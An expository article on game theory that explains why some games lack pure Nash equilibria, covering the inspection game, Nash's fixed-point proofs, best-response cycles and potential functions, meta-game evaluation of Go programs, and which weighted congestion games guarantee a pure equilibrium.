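# Games without pure Nash equilibria, and how policies are evaluated in them

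## What is a pure Nash equilibrium, and how can a game lack one?

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player would gain by changing only their own. It is pure if every player commits to a single strategy, and mixed if players may choose at random with fixed probabilities. Every game with finitely many players and strategies has a Nash equilibrium if players may randomise, but many such games have no pure one. This matters in computer science, where researchers compare learning programs by playing them against one another. The table of match results defines a game in which each side chooses a program, so a pure equilibrium would consist of one program for each side. If there is no pure equilibrium, researchers have to choose another standard for judging the programs.

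The standard setting is the normal-form game, which consists of a list of players, a finite list of strategies for each player, and a payoff to every player for every combination of strategies. The players choose simultaneously. A pure strategy profile is one such combination, in which each player chooses a single strategy without randomising. If each player has two strategies, a two-player game has four profiles and a ten-player game has 1,024. In a zero-sum game such as chess, the payoffs in every profile add up to zero, so one side's gain is the other's loss. In a general-sum game, the payoffs need not add up to any constant, and a single change of strategy may help or hurt both players.

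A strategy is a best response if it earns its player at least as much as any alternative would, given the other players' strategies. A pure Nash equilibrium is a pure strategy profile in which every player's strategy is a best response to the others. The profile is still an equilibrium if a player has another strategy that would earn the same, because switching would gain that player nothing.

### The inspection game

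An inspector decides whether to audit a tax return or trust it, and the taxpayer decides whether to cheat or comply. Each cell below gives the inspector's payoff first and the taxpayer's second.

| | Taxpayer cheats | Taxpayer complies |
|---|---|---|
| **Inspector audits** | 1, −3 | −1, 0 |
| **Inspector trusts** | −2, 2 | 0, 0 |

An audit takes effort and is worthwhile for the inspector only if the taxpayer cheats. The taxpayer gains 2 by cheating if there is no audit and loses 3 if there is one. The two players' payoffs sum to −2, −1, 0 and 0 in the four cells, so the game is general-sum.

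Suppose the inspector audits and the taxpayer cheats. The taxpayer loses 3 but would lose nothing by complying, so the taxpayer switches. The inspector now loses 1 by auditing an honest return, and switches to trust. Without an audit, the taxpayer can earn 2 by cheating instead of 0 by complying, and so cheats again. The inspector then loses 2 by trusting but would earn 1 by auditing, so the inspector switches back to auditing, which returns both players to where they began. In each of the four profiles, one player gains by switching, so the game has no pure Nash equilibrium.

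This game has no pure equilibrium because the inspector wants to audit exactly when the taxpayer cheats, and the taxpayer wants to cheat exactly when the inspector does not audit. Many real conflicts have this form. Kirstein (2009), in *Doping, the Inspection Game, and Bayesian Monitoring*, finds it between an athlete and a doping enforcer whose test is accurate but costly, and that game also has no pure equilibrium. The first example in Nash (1951), *Non-Cooperative Games*, has the same pattern. It is a two-player general-sum game with payoffs (5, −3), (−4, 4), (3, −4) and (−5, 5). In each profile one player gains by switching, so best responses cycle through all four.

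The game does have an equilibrium if the players can randomise. Suppose the inspector audits with probability *p*. Cheating then earns the taxpayer −3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 − 5*p* on average, while complying earns 0. The taxpayer should always cheat if *p* is below 2/5 and never cheat if it is above 2/5. But the inspector would always audit a taxpayer who always cheats, and never audit one who never cheats, so an equilibrium needs *p* = 2/5, where the taxpayer is indifferent. Now suppose the taxpayer cheats with probability *q*. Auditing earns the inspector *q* − (1 − *q*) = 2*q* − 1 on average and trusting earns −2*q*, and these are equal at *q* = 1/4. In the only equilibrium, the inspector audits two returns in five and the taxpayer cheats one time in four. The taxpayer earns 0 on average and the inspector −1/2.

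Each player's probability depends on the *other* player's payoffs, so a harsher penalty for cheating leads to fewer audits but doesn't reduce cheating. If the penalty for a caught cheat rises from 3 to 8, the taxpayer becomes indifferent at an audit rate of 1/5. The cheating rate stays at 1/4 because it depends on the inspector's payoffs, which don't include the penalty. The equilibrium is a pair of probabilities, not an outcome. Whichever strategies the players happen to draw, one of them would have done better by switching to their other strategy.

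### Why Nash's theorem needs randomising

Nash proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium in mixed strategies, a pure strategy being the special case in which one option has probability 1. His 1951 proof uses a rule that takes any profile of mixed strategies and returns an adjusted one. For each player and each pure strategy *a*, let *g*(*a*) be the amount the player would gain by switching to *a* outright, or zero if the switch would not help. The rule replaces the probability *x*(*a*) by

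*x*′(*a*) = (*x*(*a*) + *g*(*a*)) / (1 + the sum of all that player's gains).

Suppose the inspection game starts with the inspector trusting and the taxpayer complying. The taxpayer would gain 2 by cheating, so the new probability of cheating is (0 + 2)/(1 + 2) = 2/3. The inspector would lose by auditing, so the inspector continues to trust.

If a profile is an equilibrium, all the gains are zero and the rule changes nothing. Conversely, suppose the rule leaves a profile unchanged. Among the strategies a player is mixing, at least one must do no better than the mix as a whole, so its gain is zero. If any of the player's other strategies had a positive gain, the division would shrink the probability of the first. So no strategy has a positive gain, and the profile is an equilibrium. Nash proved that such a profile exists using Brouwer's fixed-point theorem: any continuous map from a solid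 ball to itself, or from any shape that can be continuously deformed into a ball to itself, leaves at least one point where it was.

In the inspection game, the mixed profiles form a square, with the probability of an audit along one side and the probability of cheating along the other. The equilibrium lies inside the square, at (2/5, 1/4), and the four pure profiles are its corners. The argument fails when only the corners are allowed, because a map on four separate points can move each point to the next and leave none fixed. Best responses in this game do this. Continuity doesn't prevent it, since there are no points between the corners.

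Nash's earlier and shorter proof, in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (1950), has the same requirement. It matches each profile with the set of all best replies to it and looks for a profile that belongs to its own set. The proof relies on Kakutani's theorem, which concerns maps of a convex compact set into itself, as stated in Glicksberg's *A Further Generalization of the Kakutani Fixed Point Theorem* (1952). A convex set contains the whole line segment between any two of its points, so a finite set of two or more pure profiles is never convex. Some games do have a pure equilibrium, but these theorems cannot establish it, and a proof that one exists has to draw on something particular to the game.

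### Arrows, cycles and potential functions

*Game connectivity and adaptive dynamics in many-action games* (Johnston, Savery and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard device, the best-response graph, to show how players switch strategies. The graph has a point for every pure profile. An arrow runs from one profile to another if a single player can get from the first to the second by switching to a best response that makes that player strictly better off. For the inspection game, the graph is a square whose arrows all run the same way around, from audit/cheat to audit/comply, to trust/comply, to trust/cheat, and back to audit/cheat.

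A pure Nash equilibrium is a profile with no outgoing arrow, so a game lacks one exactly when every profile has an outgoing arrow. In that case the arrows must contain a cycle. If you start at any profile and keep following arrows, you can always continue, and because there are only finitely many profiles, you eventually return to one you have already visited. The arrows you followed between the two visits form an improvement cycle, which is a sequence of profitable single-player switches that ends at its starting profile.

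A game can have a cycle of best responses and still have a pure Nash equilibrium. Suppose each side in the inspection game has a third strategy, offering to settle. If both offer, each gets 1. If only one offers, that side gets −4 and the other gets 0. Both sides offering is a pure Nash equilibrium, because a side that switched to another strategy would get 0 instead of 1. But the original cycle of four profiles remains unchanged, because neither side in it would choose to offer alone and get −4. Players who start in this cycle and always play best responses will stay in it forever and never reach the pure equilibrium. Game theorists call such a cycle a sink equilibrium.

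A game with a best-response cycle can still have a pure equilibrium. In a finite game where players move in turn and see every earlier move, a pure equilibrium always exists, and some sequence of best responses leads to one from any starting profile, although other sequences may cycle. *Schedulers, Potentials and Weak Potentials in Weakly Acyclic Games* covers several families of games with this property, including this one. Johnston and colleagues note that among games without ties that have a pure equilibrium, the share with no cycle in the best-response graph shrinks to zero as the number of players or strategies grows. Finding a cycle in a large game is therefore weak evidence that it lacks a pure equilibrium.

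The standard way to guarantee a pure Nash equilibrium is to rule out cycles with a potential function. The definition is usually given in terms of costs, where a cost is a payoff with its sign reversed. A potential function assigns a number to each profile, and that number falls whenever any player lowers their own cost by switching strategies. The same function must work for every player, however different their interests are.

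The "battle of the sexes" is a small example. Two people each choose between the opera and the movies. They get (3, 2) if both go to the opera, (2, 3) if both go to the movies, and nothing if they go separately. We can assign a number to each profile: 0 if they go to the same place, 2 if each goes alone to their own favourite, and 3 if each goes alone to the other's favourite. Every profitable switch then lowers the number by exactly the amount the switching player gains. The two profiles assigned 0 are the pure equilibria.

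A finite game with a potential function always has a pure equilibrium, because no player can profit by switching from a profile where the potential is lowest. Such a game also has the finite improvement property, which means that every sequence of profitable single-player switches ends, whatever order the players move in. The potential falls at each switch, so no profile can recur, and there are finitely many profiles. The sequence can only stop at a pure equilibrium. Conversely, if every such sequence in a finite game ends, labeling each profile with the length of the longest sequence that starts there gives a potential function.

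The inspection game cannot have a potential, because the potential would have to fall four times in a row and end at its starting value. The version with settlement offers cannot have one for the same reason, yet it has a pure equilibrium, so a potential is sufficient but not necessary for a pure equilibrium to exist. The best-known games with a potential are congestion games, in which players choose sets of resources whose costs depend on how many players use them.

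### Policies as strategies

A policy is a complete rule of behaviour, such as a trained program that selects a move in any position it meets. A meta-game is a normal-form game whose strategies are whole policies and whose payoffs are their measured results against each other. In a meta-game based on Go, a player chooses which program to send to the match rather than which move to play. Tuyls, Perolat and colleagues (2018), in *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, built one from recorded matches between versions of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, and older rivals. The table shows the row program's win rate against the column program for three of these programs, with each program's rate against itself set at one half. The three are an AlphaGo version that relies on a value network, which estimates who is winning, another that relies on a policy network, which proposes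 moves, and Zen, an earlier commercial program.

| | AlphaGo, value network | AlphaGo, policy network | Zen |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AlphaGo, value network** | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| **AlphaGo, policy network** | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| **Zen** | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.5 |

The value-network version usually beats the policy-network version, which beats Zen every time, and Zen usually beats the value-network version. If two players each choose one of these programs to play for them, the game has no pure equilibrium, because whichever program one player chooses, the other can choose one that beats it in more than half the games. A single rating per program can't represent this cycle. In *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) fitted Elo ratings, which are used in chess, to eight Go programs including these three. The ratings ranked the policy-network version highest and gave the wrong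 likely winner in two of the three pairings.

Meta-games can also be general-sum, and some have pure equilibria. Tuyls and colleagues took three policies for each player from early in a program's training on a small form of poker. Poker is zero-sum, but the training penalised illegal moves, so both players could lose at once. One of the first player's policies did better than the other two against every policy of the second player. The second player had a clear best reply to it, and these two policies formed a pure equilibrium.

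Every statement of this kind is about the table, which is only a sample. *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2024), a survey of the method, points out that a meta-game usually covers only some of the possible strategies, and that its payoffs are noisy estimates. Either limit can create or remove a pure equilibrium. Without Zen in the table above, both players would choose the value-network version. The cycle would also disappear if Zen's true win rate against that version were 0.49 instead of 0.6. An error of that size is easy to make, because when two evenly matched programs play 50 games, the first wins 30 or more about one time in ten.

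Tuyls and colleagues show that if every estimated payoff is within ε of the true one, then at an equilibrium of the estimated game, no player can gain more than 2ε by switching policies in the real game. A small ε can require many samples. In the poker game, where a player could win or lose up to 13 on a hand, they had 100 samples for each pair of policies. They would have needed 886,000 to be 95 percent sure that every estimated payoff was within 0.05 of the true one.

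## Why do unequal players destroy the guarantee that congestion games enjoy?

A congestion game has a finite set of players and a finite set of resources, and each of a player's strategies is a set of resources. Each resource has a delay that depends on how many players use it, and a player's cost is the sum of the delays on the resources they choose. The usual example is drivers choosing routes. The resources are stretches of road, a strategy is the set of stretches in one route, and a stretch takes longer when more drivers are on it. Two drivers may have different routes available, but they face the same delay on any stretch they share.

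Robert Rosenthal introduced congestion games in 1973 and proved that they all have a pure Nash equilibrium. His proof constructs a potential function and requires all players to add equally to congestion. If one driver has a car and another has a lorry, a game with only two players and three resources can lack a pure equilibrium.

### Rosenthal's proof

Write *d*ᵣ(*k*) for the delay on resource *r* when *k* players use it, and *n*ᵣ for the number of players who use it in a given profile. Rosenthal assigned to each profile the number

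Φ = the sum, over all resources *r*, of *d*ᵣ(1) + *d*ᵣ(2) + … + *d*ᵣ(*n*ᵣ).

Φ adds up the delays the players would meet if they arrived at each resource one after another. If three drivers share a road, the road contributes the delay for one driver, plus the delay for two, plus the delay for three. Φ differs from the players' total delay because all three drivers experience the delay for three.

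Now suppose one player switches from a set of resources *P* to another set *Q*, while everyone else stays put. A resource in both sets keeps the same number of users, so it changes neither the player's cost nor Φ. On a resource that is only in *P*, the player used to pay *d*ᵣ(*n*ᵣ) and now pays nothing. That resource has one user fewer, so its part of Φ loses its last term, which is also *d*ᵣ(*n*ᵣ). On a resource that is only in *Q*, the number of users rises to *n*ᵣ + 1. The player starts to pay *d*ᵣ(*n*ᵣ + 1), and Φ gains exactly that term. Adding these up gives

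change in Φ = (sum of *d*ᵣ(*n*ᵣ + 1) over resources only in *Q*) − (sum of *d*ᵣ(*n*ᵣ) over resources only in *P*) = change in the player's cost.

So Φ is a potential function. In any finite game with a potential function, a profile that minimizes it is a pure Nash equilibrium, and profitable switches made in any order must end at one.

Roughgarden (2007), in *Routing Games*, points out that the argument assumes nothing about how delays change as more players join. They may even fall, as they would if the users of a new link split the cost of building it. The argument does assume that a delay depends on how many players use a resource and not on which ones.

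Game theorists call a potential exact if, like Φ, it always changes by the same amount as the switching player's cost. *Nash Equilibria, the Price of Anarchy and the Fully Mixed Nash Equilibrium Conjecture*, a survey of these games by Gairing, Lücking and colleagues, cites a converse by Monderer and Shapley: every finite game with an exact potential can be described as a congestion game. The survey also reports that, although Rosenthal's theorem guarantees an equilibrium, finding one can be as hard as any problem in a large class of local search problems for which computer scientists had no fast method.

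### The three-resource example

Two players share three resources, *a*, *b* and *c*. Player 1 chooses either {*a*} or {*b*, *c*}, and player 2 chooses either {*b*} or {*a*, *c*}. Kesselheim and Heuser (2024), in *Algorithmic Game Theory*, set this game as an exercise at the University of Bonn and left students to find delays that make it cycle. These delays do so:

| Resource | Delay at load 1 | Delay at load 2 | Delay at load 3 |
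|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| *b* | 0 | 8 | 9 |
| *c* | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Suppose first that the players are equal, so the load on a resource is the number of players using it. Each profile below lists player 1's choice first.

| Profile | Player 1's cost | Player 2's cost | Φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ({*a*}, {*b*}) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| ({*a*}, {*a*, *c*}) | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| ({*b*, *c*}, {*a*, *c*}) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
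| ({*b*, *c*}, {*b*}) | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The profile ({*a*}, {*b*}) is a pure equilibrium. Player 1's cost is 1 and would be 8 after switching, while player 2's cost is 0 and would be 6. The profile ({*b*, *c*}, {*a*, *c*}) is also a pure equilibrium, and Φ has its lowest value, 1, at both. Φ also changes with the players' costs. If player 2 switches from the first equilibrium to {*a*, *c*}, that player's cost and Φ both rise by 6.

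In a weighted congestion game, each player has a weight, and the load on a resource is the total weight of its users. Some definitions, including the one in *On the Existence of Pure Nash Equilibria in Weighted Congestion Games* (Harks and Klimm, 2012), also multiply each player's cost by that player's weight. This doesn't affect the equilibria, because multiplying all of a player's costs by the same positive number doesn't change which strategy has the lowest cost.

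Leave player 1 with weight 1, and give player 2 weight 2. The strategies and delays stay as they were, but the costs become:

| Profile | Loads on *a*, *b*, *c* | Player 1's cost | Player 2's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ({*a*}, {*b*}) | 1, 2, 0 | 1 | 8 |
| ({*a*}, {*a*, *c*}) | 3, 0, 2 | 7 | 7 |
| ({*b*, *c*}, {*a*, *c*}) | 2, 1, 3 | 5 | 11 |
| ({*b*, *c*}, {*b*}) | 0, 3, 1 | 9 | 9 |

In the third row, for example, player 1's cost is 0 for *b* and 5 for *c*, and player 2's cost is 6 for *a* and 5 for *c*.

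The profile ({*a*}, {*b*}) was an equilibrium when the players were equal. Now player 2's cost there is 8, and switching to {*a*, *c*} lowers it to 7. Both players then use *a*, which raises player 1's cost from 1 to 7, so player 1 switches to {*b*, *c*} and lowers it to 5. Both players now use *c*, which raises player 2's cost to 11, so player 2 returns to {*b*} and lowers it to 9. The players now share *b*, which raises player 1's cost to 9, so player 1 returns to {*a*} and lowers it to 1. The four switches pass through all four profiles and return to the first, so the game has no pure equilibrium.

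### Where the proof fails

Rosenthal's proof treats the switching player as the last to arrive at each resource. This works with equal players, because the sum *d*ᵣ(1) + … + *d*ᵣ(*n*ᵣ) is the same whatever order they arrive in. With unequal players, the sum depends on the order, so the profile no longer determines a single number. Suppose both players are on *a*. If player 1 arrives first, the delays on arrival are 1 and then 7, which add up to 8. If player 2 arrives first, they are 6 and then 7, which add up to 13.

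No formula can give this game a potential, because a game with an improvement cycle cannot have one. For example, adding up the delays one unit of load at a time makes the order of arrival irrelevant, since a load of 3 on *a* always contributes 1 + 6 + 7 = 14. But a player of weight 2 who leaves *a* then removes two terms from the sum, 6 and 7, while saving only the 7 they were paying. Over the four profiles in the table, this sum is 9, 14, 12 and 17. When player 1 switches, it falls by exactly what player 1 saves, from 14 to 12 and from 17 to 9. When player 2 switches, it rises from 9 to 14 and from 12 to 17, although player 2 saves money each time.

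The deeper reason is that equal players affect each other equally, while unequal players may not. If two players of weight 1 share a resource, each has the delay at load 2 instead of load 1, so sharing adds the same delay for both. With weights 1 and 2, sharing moves player 1 from the delay at load 1 to the delay at load 3, but moves player 2 only from load 2 to load 3. On *a*, sharing adds 6 to player 1's delay and 1 to player 2's. On *b*, it adds 9 and 1. On *c*, it adds 5 to each.

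Player 2's own weight causes most of its delay on *a* and *b*, so sharing either with player 1 adds little, and player 2 cares more about having *c* alone. Sharing *a* or *b* greatly delays player 1. As a result, player 2 keeps moving to where player 1 is, and player 1 keeps moving away. The inspector and the taxpayer have the same conflict, but here both players only want to avoid delay.

Roughgarden's version of the theorem guarantees a pure Nash equilibrium in any congestion game where all players control the same amount of traffic, however large. Weight alone therefore doesn't destroy the guarantee.

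### The early counterexamples

Rosenthal found a limit to his theorem in the same year. He considered players who have several units of traffic and may split them between routes in whole units. According to Harks and Klimm, he showed that such a game may have no pure equilibrium. His players could divide their traffic, though, while player 2 in the three-resource example must put the whole weight on every resource in the chosen set.

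In *Congestion Games with Player-Specific Payoff Functions*, Milchtaich (1996) studied games in which each player puts their whole weight on one resource from a common list, and players may value the same resource differently. One application is to animals choosing where to feed, where a stronger competitor takes a larger share of the food. Milchtaich proved that a pure equilibrium always exists if the players have equal weights, even though their tastes differ and their best responses can cycle. If both weights and tastes differ, there may be no pure equilibrium.

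Milchtaich's counterexample has three players, with weights 1, 2 and 3, and three resources. All three can use one common resource, which gives each user a payoff of 1/*n* when its load is *n*. Player 3's only real alternative is a resource that nobody else wants, where player 3's payoff is 2/9. Player 3 will therefore share the common resource with player 1, since the load is then 4 and the payoff 1/4. But if player 2 is there, the load is at least 5 and the payoff at most 1/5, so player 3 leaves. He chose the other payoffs so that player 1 uses the common resource exactly when player 3 does not, and player 2 uses it exactly when player 1 does not. Suppose player 1 uses it. Then player 2 stays away, so player 3 uses it, so player 1 should leave. If player 1 stays away instead, player 2 uses it, player 3 leaves, and player 1 should come back.

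Milchtaich's example depends on players having different tastes. If each player chooses one resource from a common list and all have the same payoffs, unequal weights cannot produce a cycle, provided that extra load never makes a resource better. The proof lists the players' costs from highest to lowest. When a player makes a profitable switch, only the players already on the new resource can be worse off. Their cost now equals the newcomer's, which is lower than the newcomer's cost before the switch. Each profitable switch therefore produces a list that comes earlier in dictionary order, so no profile can recur.

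This argument fails once strategies can contain several resources. In the three-resource example, switching to {*b*, *c*} cuts player 1's cost from 7 to 5 but raises player 2's from 7 to 11, because player 2 uses *a* as well as the shared resource.

The next examples came from networks, where a strategy is a whole route and all players can have the same delays. Libman and Orda (2001), in *Atomic resource sharing in noncooperative networks*, studied users who each send all their traffic through one network resource. Milchtaich (2015), in *Network Topology and Equilibrium Existence in Weighted Network Congestion Games*, credits them with the first weighted network game that has no pure equilibrium, a game with two players of weights 1 and 2. Fotakis, Kontogiannis and Spirakis (2005), in *Selfish unsplittable flows*, constructed others in which both players travel between the same two points.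 They also showed that even very simple weighted games can lack an exact potential.

Both constructions set the delays on each link separately at loads 1, 2 and 3, which left open whether the failure depended on contrived delays or could also occur with smooth, simple formulas.

### A routing network without a pure equilibrium

In 2005, Goemans, Mirrokni and Vetta, in *Sink Equilibria and Convergence*, settled this with a network whose delays are polynomials of degree at most two. Two players send traffic from a point *s* to a point *t*, and each must use a single route. Player 1 has one unit of traffic and player 2 has two. There are two intermediate points, *v* and *w*, and six one-way links, or arcs. Roughgarden gives the delay on each arc as a function of its load *x*:

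| Arc | Delay | Load 1 | Load 2 | Load 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *s* → *v* | 3*x*² | 3 | 12 | 27 |
| *v* → *t* | *x*² + 44 | 45 | 48 | 53 |
| *s* → *w* | *x* + 33 | 34 | 35 | 36 |
| *w* → *t* | 13*x* | 13 | 26 | 39 |
| *v* → *w* | 6*x*² | 6 | 24 | 54 |
| *s* → *t* | 47*x* | 47 | 94 | 141 |

There are four routes: the direct arc, the route through *v*, the route through *w*, and the route through *v* and then *w*. Suppose player 1 takes the direct arc and player 2 goes through *v*. The following switches then occur, with costs per unit of traffic:

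1. Player 1 pays 47 on the direct arc. The route through *v* and *w* would cost 27 + 6 + 13 = 46, so player 1 switches to it.
2. Player 2 now shares the arc from *s* to *v* and pays 27 + 48 = 75. The route through *w* would cost 35 + 39 = 74, so player 2 switches.
3. Player 1 now shares the arc from *w* to *t* and pays 3 + 6 + 39 = 48. Player 1 returns to the direct arc and pays 47.
4. Player 2 has the route through *w* alone and pays 35 + 26 = 61. The route through *v* would cost 12 + 48 = 60, so player 2 returns to it.

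This cycle rules out a pure equilibrium at four of the sixteen profiles. The players' best responses rule out the other twelve. Player 1 always has a single best response, which is either the direct arc or the route through *v* and *w*. Player 2's only best response is the route through *v* if player 1 takes the direct arc, and the route through *w* if player 1 goes through *v* and *w*. Any pure equilibrium would therefore have to be in the cycle, so the game has none. The four profiles in the cycle form the game's only sink equilibrium, the solution concept that Goemans and colleagues proposed for such cases.

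This game too would have a pure Nash equilibrium if the players had equal traffic. With one unit each, player 1 could go through *v* and *w* at a cost of 22 while player 2 took the direct arc at a cost of 47, and neither would gain by switching.

Each switch in the cycle reduces the player's delay by exactly 1, which is never much more than 2 percent. Drivers who ignored savings that small would stay on their routes. A small difference also matters in Milchtaich's example on a network of the same shape, where one arc has a delay of αx². The game has no pure equilibrium if α is 9/8, but it has exactly one if α is 10/9, which is little more than 1 percent smaller. Someone estimating that delay from measurements would need to be very accurate to know whether the game had a pure equilibrium.

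### Every finite game is a weighted network game

Milchtaich states a theorem from his own earlier work that every finite game, including those with no pure equilibrium, is equivalent to some weighted network congestion game. The two games differ only in the names of their players and strategies. The network may reserve some links for particular players, and some costs may be negative, but extra load never lowers a link's cost. With equal weights, the same construction is possible only for games that have an exact potential.

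A network routing game can therefore reproduce the inspection game exactly if its two players have different weights, but not if their weights are equal. Since weighted games can reproduce any finite game, guaranteeing a pure equilibrium requires restricting something else, such as the delays or the shape of the network. Fotakis and colleagues had already shown in 2005 that restricting the delays can work, by proving that every weighted network game with linear delays has a pure equilibrium.

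## Exactly which weighted congestion games are sure to have a pure equilibrium?

Each theorem that guarantees a pure Nash equilibrium in weighted congestion games restricts only one of three things: how delays grow with load, which sets of resources a player can choose between, or the shape of the network. A game that doesn't meet a theorem's restriction may still have a pure equilibrium, but some other game with the same kind of delays, strategies or network has none.

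### Restricting the delays

A delay function describes how quickly a road slows down as it fills. Harks and Klimm worked out which continuous delay functions guarantee a pure equilibrium no matter who drives, how large their vehicles are or where they want to go.

With two players, every delay function must be monotonic, which means that it either never falls or never rises as load grows. Any two nonconstant delay functions must also be affine transformations of each other, so that *c*₁(*x*) = *a* *c*₂(*x*) + *b* for some constants *a* and *b*. The delays *x*² and 5*x*² + 7 can therefore appear in the same game, but *x* and *x*² cannot.

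With three or more players, only two families of delay functions guarantee a pure equilibrium. Either every delay is affine (α*x* + β), or every delay has the form αe^(φ*x*) + β with the same φ for all resources. In both families, α and β may differ between resources.

| Delays in the game | Two players | Three or more players |
|---|---|---|
| α*x* + β | guaranteed | guaranteed |
| αe^*x* + β | guaranteed | guaranteed |
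| α*x*⁴ + β | guaranteed | not guaranteed |
| *x* and *x*² together | not guaranteed | not guaranteed |
| e^*x* and e^(2*x*) together | not guaranteed | not guaranteed |

If the delays satisfy these conditions, every sequence of profitable switches ends, so players cannot cycle. Otherwise, some game with those delays has no pure equilibrium, and its players can keep switching forever.

The proof starts with delays that are not monotonic. Suppose two players, with weights 1 and 2, each choose one of two identical resources, whose delay is 1 at load 1, 3 at load 2 and 2 at load 3. Player 1 has a delay of 1 alone and 2 when they share a resource, while player 2 has a delay of 3 alone and 2 when they share. Player 1 therefore leaves whenever they share, and player 2 follows, so the game cycles through all four profiles and has no pure equilibrium. By Harks and Klimm's Monotonicity Lemma, every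 continuous function that is not monotonic allows this cycle for some pair of weights.

Two monotonic delays can produce the same conflict if they have different shapes. Suppose resources *p* and *q* have delay *x*², and *r* and *s* have delay 4.5*x*. Player 1, with weight 1, chooses {*p*, *r*} or {*q*, *s*}. Player 2, with weight 2, chooses {*p*, *s*} or {*q*, *r*}. In every profile the players share exactly one resource, and their costs depend only on which kind it is:

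| Shared resource | Player 1's cost | Player 2's cost |
|---|---|---|
| *p* or *q* (delay *x*²) | 9 + 4.5 = 13.5 | 9 + 9 = 18 |
| *r* or *s* (delay 4.5*x*) | 13.5 + 1 = 14.5 | 13.5 + 4 = 17.5 |

Player 1 prefers that they share a resource with delay *x*², and player 2 prefers that they share one with delay 4.5*x*. Either player can change which of the two kinds they share by switching strategies, so one of them always gains by switching.

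The cause is the difference between the two delays, *x*² − 4.5*x*, which is −3.5, −5 and −4.5 at loads 1, 2 and 3. It falls and then rises, so it has the same effect as a single delay that is not monotonic. If one delay is an affine transformation of the other, every combination of the two is monotonic. Otherwise, some combination of whole-number multiples of the two is not monotonic, and Harks and Klimm turn it into a game by using several copies of each resource.

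A third player makes the conditions stricter. A third player with only one strategy adds a fixed load δ to the resources in it, so the other two players face the delay *c*(*x* + δ) there instead of *c*(*x*). The two-player condition then requires *c*(*x* + δ) to be an affine transformation of *c*(*x*) for every δ. The delay *x*² fails because (*x* + 1)² contains the term 2*x*, so it is not a multiple of *x*² plus a constant. Affine delays meet the condition because shifting them only adds a constant, and exponential delays meet it because shifting them only multiplies them by a constant. No other continuous delay does, because the condition makes each increase between evenly spaced loads a fixed multiple of the one before, so the increases are either all equal or geometric.

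Harks and Klimm illustrate this with the delay *x*³ on each of six resources. Players 1 and 2 have weights 1 and 2 and two strategies each, and a third player of weight 1 always uses the same two resources. In two of the four profiles, player 1's total delay is 62 and player 2's is 81. In the other two, they are 66 and 80. Either player can move the game from one pair of profiles to the other, so one of them always gains by switching and there is no pure equilibrium. When player 2 gains, its delay falls by only about 1 percent.

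### Why affine and exponential delays work

Rosenthal's sum of the delays on arrival depends on the order in which players arrive when their weights differ. If delays are affine, multiplying each delay by the arriving player's weight makes the sum the same for every order. *Algorithmic Game Theory Assignment 4* (Hoefer, Varricchio and Schecker, 2022) sets the proof as an exercise.

When players of weights 1 and 2 share a resource with delay α*x* + β, the total is (α + β) + 2(3α + β) = 7α + 3β if the lighter player arrives first. If the heavier player arrives first, the total is 2(2α + β) + (3α + β) = 7α + 3β. In general, each pair of players on the resource contributes α times the product of their weights, whichever came first.

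We can therefore treat any player as the last to arrive. When a player switches, the total over all resources changes by that player's weight times the change in their delay, so the total is a potential function. The method fails with the delay *x*² because the total then depends on the order of arrival. For two players with weights 1 and 2, it is 1 × 1 + 2 × 9 = 19 if the lighter player arrives first and 2 × 4 + 1 × 9 = 17 if the heavier one does. *Characterizing the Existence of Potential Functions in Weighted Congestion Games* (Harks, Klimm and Möhring, 2011) proved that affine delays are the only ones for which every weighted congestion game has an exact potential.

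Exponential delays need a different potential. Suppose the delay on every resource is 2 to the power of its load, and add up these delays, counting each resource once. If a player of weight 1 leaves a resource, the resource's delay halves, so the sum falls by half the delay the player had there. If a player of weight 2 leaves, the delay drops to a quarter, so the sum falls by three quarters of the delay the player had there. When a player joins a resource, the sum rises by the same fraction of the player's new delay there. A switch therefore changes the sum by a fixed fraction of the change in the player's total delay, and this fraction depends only on the player's weight, so the sum is a potential.

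That fraction may differ between players but must be the same on every resource, so all the exponentials need the same φ. If one resource had delay 4 to the power of its load, a player of weight 1 who left it would remove three quarters of their delay from the sum instead of half.

### Queues and roads

Two standard delay formulas for real networks are neither affine nor exponential. In the M/M/1 queue, a basic model of a server with random arrivals and service times, the average delay is 1/(*u* − *x*), where *u* is the capacity and *x* the load. For roads, Harks and Klimm cite a US Bureau of Public Roads formula in which delay grows with the fourth power of traffic. They conclude that for each formula there is a three-player game that has the same delay function on every link and no pure equilibrium.

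A two-player game with M/M/1 delays is sure to have a pure equilibrium if every link has the same capacity. A two-player game with fourth-power delays is sure to have one even if some roads are much slower than others, because every delay function α*x*⁴ + β is an affine transformation of *x*⁴.

An engineer who uses these formulas therefore can't guarantee stable traffic without knowing something about the users. But the theorem only shows that bad cases exist, not how common they are among real networks.

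The cycles also need players large enough that one player's move noticeably changes a delay. *Non-Potential Congestion Games with a Continuum of Players* (2026) studies the opposite case, in which each player is negligible. It notes that if all contributions to congestion add up to a single load, rescaling each player's costs produces a potential, whatever the shape of the delays. If congestion depends on several loads, such as the space vehicles occupy and the fumes they emit, and players contribute to these in different proportions, there may be no potential. The paper proves that an equilibrium still exists and is unique under its assumptions, without using a potential.

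### Restricting the strategy sets

If delays can be any functions that never fall as load grows, whether a pure equilibrium is guaranteed depends on the sets of resources that players choose between. The structure that guarantees one is a matroid. For example, suppose a player must connect several towns with cables, using no more links than necessary. Each possible set of links is a strategy. If the player removes one link, the towns split into two groups, and any other valid set must contain a link that reconnects them. The player can therefore always replace the removed link with one from the other set and still connect all the towns.

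A player's strategies form a matroid (strictly, the bases of one) if, for any two strategies *S* and *T*, the player can replace any one resource that is only in *S* with some resource that is only in *T* and obtain another valid strategy. All the strategies therefore contain the same number of resources. Choosing any two resources from a list gives a matroid, but choosing between {*a*} and {*b*, *c*}, as in the three-resource example, does not.

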